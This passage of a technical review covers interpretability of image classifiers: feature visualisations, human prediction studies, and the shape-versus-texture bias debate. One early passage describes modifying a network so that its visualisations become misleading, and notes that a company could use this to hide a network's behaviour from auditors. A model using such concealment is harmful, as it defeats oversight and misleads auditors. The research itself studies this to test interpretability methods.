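The modification uses a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. The modification connects the unit to the network's existing feather detector when the input is a photograph, and to its doughnut detector when the input is synthetic. The classifier correctly identified 99.49% of new images. When the team modified every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

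Their other method needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually excite a filter much more strongly than any photograph does, so the team gave one layer of ResNet-50 extra filters that stay at zero until their input reaches that higher range. Gradient ascent then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in the layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

The experiments show that a picture can be completely unrelated to how a filter behaves on photographs. They don't show that published pictures are false, because no ordinary network contains these additions. A company could use them to hide what its network does from an auditor who relies on such pictures, although Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether this is realistic.

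To look for a similar problem in an unmodified network, they synthesised images for units in GoogLeNet's last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They fed these images back into the network and compared the activity in every earlier layer with the activity that photographs of the same class produce. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the level for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes.

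In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity score was close to zero. A synthesised "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. The team concludes that the synthesised images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

A good picture might score below 1 for harmless reasons. For example, photographs of aeroplanes often include blue sky, which a picture of the aeroplane alone would lack. But such differences are unlikely to explain scores near zero in the middle layers, where *Feature Visualization* reports object parts. The comparison used pictures of whole classes, and the results could differ for pictures of individual high-layer filters.

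### What an ideal picture could prove

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better way of synthesising images could solve the problem. They assume that a filter's response always lies between 0 and 1, and that the viewer knows exactly which image excites it most, which excites it least, and the response to each. The viewer must then predict the filter's response to any other image.

Anyone can guess the midpoint between the two extremes and never be wrong by more than half the range. The team proves that, without stronger assumptions about the filter, the pictures cannot guarantee anything better. For every filter $f$ and every way of turning its pictures into predictions, another filter $f'$ exists that has exactly the same pictures and satisfies

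$$\max_x\,|f'(x) - \hat{f}(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

where $\hat{f}(x)$ is the predicted response to image $x$. For instance, two filters might both give 1 for the same picture of a zebra's head and 0 for the same grey rectangle. If one gives 0.9 for a striped sofa and the other gives 0.1, any single prediction for the sofa will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

This result holds even if the viewer knows that $f$ is a neural network trained in the usual way. A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot be sure even whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The viewer can predict this if the response is known to change slowly enough as the image changes. The viewer can predict responses exactly if the function is constant, or if it is a straight-line function of a single number, but a photograph contains many thousands of numbers.

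The theorems concern guarantees, and the inequality concerns the worst error over all possible images, including ones no camera would produce. A picture could mislead in rare cases and still accurately show how a filter responds to most photographs. To find out how often pictures help in practice, researchers have to test them on people.

### Whether people can predict a filter's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test for filters inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a filter in GoogLeNet and nine that excited it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

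With synthesised images, the ten participants were right 82% of the time. With photographs, which the team had intended only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered several seconds faster. Without images to learn from, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one image that excited the filter and none that didn't, the scores fell to about 65% and 73% respectively. Experts did no better than other people, and filters the researchers had picked for clarity were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

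The filters that people predicted best seemed to have clear object parts or shapes in their images. This gives some support to the view that filters detect parts, but the task doesn't test whether they detect parts or textures, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the filter's range of responses. If one shows a dog and the other a lorry, a participant who thinks the filter detects dogs' heads and one who thinks it detects brown fur will both choose the dog. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly.

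The 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues required more precise knowledge of what excites a filter. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different place covered by a square of an averaged colour such as grey-brown, and had to choose the copy that excited the filter more. One square was placed where it reduced the filter's response most, and the other where it reduced the response least.

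People scored 60% without example images, 67% with synthesised ones and 66–67% with different kinds of photograph. The experiment's two lead researchers, who took the test as experts, did only slightly better. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, scored 63%. The example images therefore helped, but synthesised ones had no clear advantage over photographs in identifying the cause of a response, which was supposed to be their strength. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a filter responds to parts or textures, since a square 90 pixels wide can hide both the shape of a dog's head and its fur.

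### Harder tests and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used 767 units from nine networks to repeat the task of choosing between two photographs. People who were shown photographs as examples chose correctly about 80% of the time across the networks. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt was harder.

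The team then gave participants a harder task for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on images with captions. Participants still learned from the most extreme examples, but the new photographs came from around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very top. Scores dropped steeply, and with synthesised examples they fell almost to chance. Seeing what excites a filter most therefore helps people surprisingly little in predicting its response, even to photographs that excite it more than 98% of others do.

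Some of the 80% success on the easier task also came from elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the images that excited a unit most with images from the middle of its ranking, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Guessing would have given 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because they could still see the images that excited the unit least and reject the new photograph that resembled those. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 data (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32 leads when the scores with mid-ranked images are subtracted as baselines.

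Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. In one, participants click where they expect a response in a new photograph. In the other, they describe in their own words what causes the response. The team tested six vision transformers, using features instead of single neurons. Features are combinations of neurons that an algorithm extracts to separate mixed patterns. The typical clicking score ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance.

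Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but that network had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions. The team used a model that links pictures with text to score how well each description matched crops of the images. A crop of a furry head could match both "fur" and "dog's head".

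Networks whose features responded in compact areas were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between compactness and the clicking score. That correlation comes from only six networks, and the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link of this kind across individual units. If the link is real, people might find the interpretable CNN's filters clearer just because its mask turns every response into a compact blob.

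People prefer the pictures that newer synthesis methods produce. *VITAL* (2025) reports that, in a study with 58 participants, its pictures received about ten times as many high ratings as those from other methods, including when people judged how well a picture of an inner neuron matched the photographs that excite it. But a picture can match those photographs by reproducing everything in them, including parts that the neuron ignores. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) ran a prediction test of another recent method, but only on output units, so the test doesn't show whether the method helps with high-layer filters.

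### Pictures as hypotheses

The pictures are still useful. People do better with them than without them, and a picture can suggest a possibility that nobody would otherwise have tested. Labels for animal parts would never have revealed the grass filter that Zeiler and Fergus found. Their pictures also showed faults in the first two layers of AlexNet, including patterns caused by moving the filters in steps that were too large. This led Zeiler and Fergus to reduce the filters' width from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from 4 to 2, and a separate measurement confirmed that the network then classified images more accurately.

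Neuroscientists use synthesised images in the same way. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes images that a model predicted would excite particular areas of the human visual system. The researchers showed some of these images to people in a brain scanner to measure the actual responses.

Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using synthesised pictures to explore what a filter responds to, but not to confirm it, and advise combining them with photographs and other methods. If the pictures for a filter suggest a dog's head, for example, a researcher can test the filter separately on the other things they contain, such as fur, a dark eye and a curved muzzle. The researcher can also trace the connection weights to see which earlier filters feed into this one.

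## Changing shape and texture in the image

A researcher can test whether a filter responds to fur or to a dog's head by showing it fur without a head. In similar experiments on whole networks, researchers change or remove the shape or the texture in an image and record which class the network assigns. In the best known of these experiments, from 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks classify images mostly by texture. Researchers have since disputed that conclusion with further experiments. All these experiments measure the network's classifications, so they are only indirect evidence about individual filters.

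### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture from photographs by turning them into black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. People recognised both much better than networks did. But a network trained only on photographs might fail on a line drawing just because it differs so much from the training images. The team therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs but whose shape and texture suggested different objects.

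They made them with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another and uses a trained convolutional network to compare the two. From the picture that supplies the shape, such as a cat, the method records a layer's responses at every position. From the picture that supplies the texture, such as a close-up of elephant skin, it records how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over all positions:

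$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}\,F_{jp}$$

Here $F_{ip}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$. The sum covers the whole feature map, so it discards information about position, which suits a pattern whose statistics are the same everywhere. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses resemble the cat's and its sums resemble those of the elephant skin.

The team combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures to produce 1,280 images in 16 categories. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The team told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

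A network's shape bias is its share of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 of these images. Its label matches the shape in 12, the texture in 48 and neither in 40. Its shape bias is 12 divided by 60, or 20%. The score leaves out the other 40 images, so a network whose labels matched the shape in 2 images and the texture in 8 would get the same score.

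People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

To test whether networks could learn to use shape instead, the team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, which shows that the preference for texture is not a fixed property of the architecture. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on the photographs themselves. A network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on the photographs reached 76.7%.

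These four networks date from 2012 to 2015. The score for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has barely changed since then, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it at 23% in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They also tested three OpenCLIP models, which are transformers trained on images with captions, and two of them had scores that did not differ significantly from an even split between shape and texture. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that several recent transformers could still separate objects from their backgrounds after the researchers randomised the textures. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard networks still mostly follow texture on conflict images made from a smaller version of ImageNet, while networks that also learn from language rely more on shape. Texture bias therefore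 depends on the network and how it was trained.

### What fits in a 33-pixel patch

The texture hypothesis would be implausible if small patches contained too little information to classify photographs. Brendel and Bethge tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). They built a model called BagNet by replacing many of the filters in ResNet-50 that were three positions wide with filters one position wide, which limits the receptive field in the top layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels.

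BagNet converts each patch into 2,048 numbers and uses a weighted sum of them to score the patch for every class. It then averages the scores over all the patches. The average doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so the network has no information about how they fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for a bicycle than an actual bicycle, because the frame and saddle add no evidence of wheels.

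With 33-pixel patches, BagNet had the correct class among its five highest-scoring guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93% on this measure, called top-5 accuracy. A 33-pixel patch covers only about 2% of a photograph 224 pixels wide. With 17-pixel patches, BagNet still reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

These figures show that global shape isn't necessary for high accuracy on ImageNet. They don't show that the patches contain only texture. Brendel and Bethge collected the patches that gave the most evidence for each class, and many of them would be hard to call textures:

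- For flamingos, the patches showed beaks.
- For the tench, a large fish, they showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.
- For bridegrooms, they showed the place where the suit meets the neck.
- For book jackets, they showed lettering, which led the network to mistake T-shirts and websites for books.

The beak and the fingers are both object parts, but the fingers belong to the wrong object. The edge between suit and neck is a local shape without a name. Lettering consists of local shapes that repeat over an area, so a page of it is a texture. Brendel and Bethge also observed that most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects and, for animals, on eyes and legs. One error did come from texture, though, when a green blanket looked like guacamole.

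Geirhos and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much local shape contributes. They trained and tested BagNets on ordinary ImageNet and on the version repainted in the styles of paintings, with these top-5 accuracies:

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
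| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The team presents the low scores as proof that the repainted set requires a network to combine information over long distances. But five random guesses out of 1,000 classes would be right 0.5% of the time, so 48.9% is also a high score for patches without their original texture. Unless the repainting left much of the texture intact, most of that accuracy must come from local shape. Accuracy rises with patch size, from 10.0% to 48.9%, as one would expect if larger patches contain more recognisable pieces of objects.

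Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work like BagNet. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves the pairwise sums described above and discards the layout. The accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images very difficult to recognize. The accuracy on scrambled images may be inflated, because the algorithm builds each image to match statistics of a network's responses. In another test, they covered several patches of a photograph, singly and then all together. When the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 of covering them together was close to the sum of the separate effects, as it would be for BagNet. Deeper networks combined distant patches more, so BagNet is a better model of VGG-16 than of those networks.

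### How training affects the choice

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked why ImageNet-trained networks prefer texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, to classify by shape in one task and by texture in the other. One set of images showed large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so the two tasks differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less time and data to learn the large letter than the small ones. They concluded that the preference comes from training on ImageNet, not from an inability to learn shape.

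One cause they found was random cropping, a routine part of training in which a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as small as 8% of its area, is enlarged to the full input size. These crops often lose most of an object's outline but keep plenty of its texture. When the team used central crops instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50, from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet and from 11.2% to 15.8% for VGG-16. ImageNet accuracy fell by several points for all three.

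They also altered the training photographs by distorting the colours, blurring them or adding noise. The effects added up:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
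| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times the training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The final network chose shape more often than texture without having trained on any paintings, and the middle columns show that it named more shapes. Shape bias can also rise mostly because a network gets worse at identifying textures. Applying an edge filter to the training photographs raised shape bias from 19.5% to 24.8%, but shape answers increased only from 11.7% to 12.8%, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9%.

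Other changes had less effect on shape bias. ResNet-50 networks trained without class labels scored between 14.4% and 37.0%. The highest score came from SimCLR, a method that relies on heavily altered photographs, but a network trained with labels and the same alterations scored 40.4%. Replacing the convolutions with a form of attention made little difference (20.2% compared with 23.2%), and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, although training specifically for shape usually reduced accuracy.

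Hermann and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's labels may also encourage networks to use texture, since they include many dog breeds with similar shapes. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) reports a result that fits this idea. It compares a standard ResNeXt-50 with one whose filter weights were spaced further apart, which was intended to favour shape. The second network was 3.1 percentage points better on sketches and 26.5 points worse on dog breeds. Wider spacing may also blur fine local shape, so reduced use of texture may not account for the whole loss on dog breeds. The paper describes texture bias as inherent to convolutional architecture, which is hard to reconcile with the networks that switched to shape after different training.

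### Shape that the decision leaves out

In their most important experiment for the debate about filters, Hermann and colleagues took AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks trained on central crops, froze all the weights, and recorded the last convolutional layer's responses to images with conflicting shape and texture cues. They then trained a simple classifier to identify either the shape or the texture from those responses. With 16 categories, guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

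| Network | Shape named correctly | Texture named correctly | Network's own shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 28.4% |

AlexNet's top convolutional layer therefore held more usable information about shape than about texture, even though the network usually classified images by texture. The layers after it discard some of the shape information. In AlexNet, the classifier named shapes less accurately as the team applied it to later classifying layers. In ResNet-50, accuracy fell when the network averaged each feature map over all positions, which discards the location of each response.

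The classifier's success shows that a network with a low shape bias can still have shape information in its high layers. It doesn't show how the layer represents shape, or whether the shape is global or local. As with the explanatory graph, it also doesn't show that any single filter detects a part, because the classifier had access to the whole layer and learned from shape labels.

### Removing one cue at a time

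Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict images themselves. They make three criticisms of how the 2018 experiment worked:

- The textures also contained colours and local shapes, including pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer could have had another cause.
- Style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object. Networks add up evidence from the whole image, and this gave the texture more space than the shape.
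- Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also argue that a forced choice measures which cue stands out more, which can differ from the cue a network needs in an ordinary photograph. To test how much the network needs a cue, they remove it from photographs and measure how accurate the network remains.

They disrupt shape by cutting the image into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the whole object but leaves many of its pieces intact. They call this removing global shape. A six-by-six grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also cuts through the pieces, which they call removing local shape. They reduce texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur while mostly preserving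 sharp edges. They remove colour by converting the image to grey.

Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. The people chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. These are some of the results, as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
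| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training can greatly reduce this reliance, though some newer networks, such as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, don't improve. The pattern also depends on the subject matter. Removing texture did more harm to networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs, and removing colour did more harm to many of those trained on medical images.

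People can prefer shape without needing it. They chose shape almost every time in the 2018 experiment, yet here they kept 97% of their accuracy when the pieces of the object were out of order. They can recognize a cat without its outline when the head is still visible, even if they normally use the outline too. Similarly, the 83% for the basic ResNet-50 shows that the network often does not need global shape, though it may still use it.

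### How fair is the comparison?

The gap between 80% and 28% is not decisive because the two alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived, using nearly the same settings as in the main experiment. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the six-by-six shuffle left all of the texture and about 18% of the shape. A network that needed both cues equally could therefore do worse on the shuffled images just because the shuffle removed more shape than the filter removed texture. The team acknowledges that its methods reduce cues without eliminating them. It reports similar patterns with other methods, including a blur that removes more texture but also damages shape.

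Shuffling also creates sharp lines where the squares meet. The team checked their effect by drawing the same lines over unshuffled photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with shuffling. The lines therefore accounted for up to half of the loss, although they also cover small bits of shape. For ConvNeXt V2, the figures were 91% and 35%, so the lines mattered much less.

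Some of the apparent progress in newer networks may come from CutMix, a training method that pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Burgert and colleagues list eight networks as trained with CutMix, and these kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy after the six-by-six shuffle. The four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. Training on images with straight-edged fragments could help networks in this test without making them less dependent on local shape in ordinary photographs. The pattern is only suggestive, because the networks differ in many other ways. The team also warns that alterations used in training may resemble those in the test.

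The two sides also use the word "texture" differently. The bilateral filter removes fine surface detail within a 12-pixel window, so a zebra's broad stripes would mostly remain, although they are texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition. A network that recognised the zebra by those stripes would therefore appear not to rely on texture in this test.

Results for individual classes support this concern. By this measure, classification depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Reliance on local shape was unusually low for exceptions such as zebras, corn, spiders' webs and stone walls. Shuffling squares of a zebra image still leaves something that looks like stripes. The average therefore fits most classes but gives little guidance about a filter for a striped animal, where a part and a texture are easiest to confuse.

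Treating local shape as its own category resolves much of the disagreement. In a conflict image made from a picture of many bottles, the "texture" contains bottle-shaped edges, so a network that relies on local shape would classify the image as "bottle". Burgert and colleagues suggest that the 2018 results may reflect this reliance on local shape. Both experiments, like BagNet, indicate that older networks depended heavily on small patterns and comparatively little on how those patterns fit together, though the two papers use different names for the patterns.

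### Newer ways to measure the two cues

Kim and colleagues agree that the conflict images are faulty. In their test, people asked to name both cues identified the shape in 78% of the images but the texture in only 42%. Someone who can't recognise the texture has little choice but to answer with the shape, so the human score of 95.9% partly reflects the quality of the images.

Restricting the answers to a few categories also distorts the scores, because a network whose first guess is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" isn't an option. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, convolutional networks named the correct shape in about 4% of the images and the correct texture in 21%. With the restriction, these figures rose to 20% and 30%.

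Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents one cue at a time. For ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, the network sees white outlines on black. For ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and cheetahs, it sees rearranged patches from inside the object. The score for each cue is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct class among all 1,000:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

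If a network ranks the correct class first, second and tenth for three images, its sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53. Separate scores for shape and texture avoid the problem with the ratio, because a network that gets worse at texture no longer appears to have improved at shape.

On this measure, a standard ResNet-50 was almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. This supports Burgert and colleagues' view that the original experiment overstated the role of texture. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate models tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so it may be misleading to treat the two as competing cues.

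Kim and colleagues are less favourable to the shuffling method. They tested 32 ResNet-50s, including some whose training should increase the use of shape, and found that Burgert and colleagues' measure often failed to show the expected shift, while REFINED-BIAS did show it. But the shift was an assumption, and a measure can fail to show it because the training didn't work as intended. REFINED-BIAS also uses different classes for shape and texture, so it can show that a network recognises hourglasses by their outline and cheetahs by their spots, but not which cue it uses for a cheetah in an ordinary photograph. When the team added less distinctive classes, the results became mixed.

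*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) replaces shuffling with a smooth warping of the image, because shuffling creates artificial borders and can mix pieces of the object with the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) scores 86 networks on how well they process the arrangement of a whole object. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor the usual shape bias fully explained those scores, so a network can evidently have a high shape bias without being equally good at processing global shape.

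Kim and colleagues found a likely reason. Networks tended to recognise shape well in the conflict images for the same classes that they recognised well from edges, but not for those they recognised well from silhouettes. The "shape" in shape bias may therefore be largely local too.

### From a decision to a filter

A class score combines the responses of many filters, so the winning class doesn't show what any one of them detects. Suppose one filter detects cats' heads perfectly and adds 6 to the score for "cat", while five filters for wrinkled skin each add 2 to the score for "elephant". For the cat with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 10 to 6. The experiment counts this as a texture decision, even though one of the six filters detects an object part.

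AlexNet and VGG-16 differed greatly in their decisions but hardly at all in how well their filters detected parts. AlexNet had a much higher shape bias than VGG-16, both in the 2018 experiment and in Hermann and colleagues' tests. Yet in the 105-part test by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, the top layers of the two networks scored almost the same when trained only on ImageNet. This comparison covers only two networks, which is too few to establish a rule.

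A preference for shape also doesn't show that the higher layers represent object parts. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs mostly classifies images by shape, but it might do so using filters for short curves and corners rather than for whole parts such as a head.

Reliance on local shape still supports the view that higher layers represent object parts better than reliance on texture would. Burgert and colleagues define local shape as shape at the level of parts, and their result fits that scale. The basic ResNet-50 performed fairly well with squares 75 pixels wide and badly with squares 37 pixels wide, so much of what it relied on was probably too big for the smaller squares. In a photograph where an animal fills the frame, something that size could be a head, but it could equally be an unnamed piece of an object, such as the edge between a suit and a neck.

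Pieces of shape, such as a short, hooked curve, are neither parts nor textures in Zhang and colleagues' division, so evidence against texture isn't necessarily evidence for parts. A filter for beaks and a filter for any short, hooked curve would both respond to a flamingo's beak, and shuffling small squares of the image would disrupt both responses.

In one of Brendel and Bethge's examples, BagNet and VGG-16 both misclassified a photograph of a cleaver beside some cut cucumber, which BagNet labelled a Granny Smith apple. The patches that counted most towards "apple" showed the curved green edges of the cucumber pieces. A filter for that edge would look like a detector for the rim of an apple in any test that used only photographs of apples.

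## Measuring features inside the network

We can learn little about what individual filters detect from a network's class labels, or from a classifier like Hermann and colleagues', which uses a whole layer at once. Other researchers have measured how much each unit's response depends on shape or texture, or examined the weights that produce it.

### Pairs that share a shape or a texture

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimate how much of a layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They used style transfer to repaint photographs of single objects from Pascal VOC in five textures each. Two versions of the same photograph form a shape pair, and photographs of two different kinds of object repainted in the same texture form a texture pair. If a unit encodes shape, its responses to the two images in a shape pair should be correlated across pairs.

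The team measures this with the correlation coefficient. For a unit whose responses to the two images of pair $p$ are $a_p$ and $b_p$, with means $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ over all the pairs, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_p (a_p - \bar{a})(b_p - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_p (a_p - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_p (b_p - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Suppose there are four pairs of images, and both images in a pair show the same shape: a bird, a bus, a cat or a sofa. A unit responds to the first image of each pair with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, and to the second with 2, 1, 4 and 3. Both sets have a mean of 2.5. Multiplying the two deviations from the mean gives 0.75 for every pair, or 3 in total, and the squared deviations add up to 5 in each set, so the correlation is 3/5, or 0.6. For four pairs that share a texture instead, the same unit responds with 1, 2, 3 and 4, then 3, 1, 4 and 2. The products now add up to zero, so the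 correlation is zero, and the unit carries information about shape but none about texture. If the responses follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that the responses to the two images share at least $-\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - 0.6^2)$ bits of information, or about 0.32 bits.

The team adds up the correlations over all units to get one score for shape and one for texture. A softmax then turns these two scores, and a fixed baseline score for the remainder, into shares of the layer. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The paper describes these shares as numbers of neurons, but a unit that correlates moderately on both kinds of pair adds to both scores.

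These are the shares for the five stages of ResNet-50, trained either on ImageNet photographs or on the version repainted in the styles of paintings:

| Stage | Photographs: shape | Photographs: texture | Repainted: shape | Repainted: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
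| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

The share for shape grows with depth, as the older account of the layers would predict, but in the last stage of the network trained only on photographs, the share for texture is still twice as large. Training on repainted images has most of its effect in that stage. A network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on photographs ends up close to the one trained only on photographs, with 18.4% for shape and 31.2% for texture.

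AlexNet is more balanced, with shares of 21.3% for shape and 24.5% for texture in its top convolutional layer. By the second classifying layer after that, the shape share has fallen to 18.0% and the texture share has risen to 30.6%. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that AlexNet's later layers discard some of the shape information that its convolutional layers hold.

The absolute figures are less reliable. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the shape share is 349 of 2,048 dimensions. BagNet with 9-pixel patches still gets 276, although it cannot see the whole outline of anything larger than a patch. One reason may be that short edges remain after repainting, so a filter for local shape also responds similarly to both images in a shape pair. The softmax may also contribute. With scores of 0 for shape, 0.6 for texture and 1 for the baseline, it would assign 18% of the layer to shape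 even though the shape score is zero. Islam and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the baseline, and they rely on comparisons between networks. In those comparisons, the shape figure rises as expected, from 276 to 284 when BagNet's patches are enlarged to 33 pixels, and from 349 to 371 in the deeper ResNet-152.

The team defines shape as an object's silhouette, but the two images in a shape pair also share inner contours, the object's position and the layout of the background. A unit that responds to a horizon, or to anything large in the middle of the picture, would therefore add to the shape score. The estimate doesn't measure object parts.

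### Recovering an object's outline

In a second experiment, Islam and colleagues tested whether a network's responses contain the outlines of objects. They froze the network and trained a small read-out, consisting of one or three convolutional layers, to mark every pixel as object or background. A separate read-out assigned each pixel to a category such as "horse". The score is the mean IoU with hand-drawn regions. For ResNet-50 with three-layer read-outs, the results were:

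| Network beneath the read-out | Object or background | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained to classify ImageNet | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained for this task | 82.2% | 68.1% |

The first row shows that a read-out can find objects moderately well even on top of random filters. On both scores, the ImageNet network closes about 90% of the gap between that baseline and the network trained for the task. The ImageNet network was not trained to mark pixels, so its top layer evidently contains good information about where objects are.

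Object location can also be read out at an earlier stage of the network than category, and it is learned sooner in training. With one-layer read-outs, the object-or-background score is about the same in stages 4 and 5 (70.8% and 70.6%), while the category score rises from 33.9% to 50.9%. Within the first 10 of 90 passes through the ImageNet training data, the network reached 97% of its final object-or-background score and 88% of its final category score.

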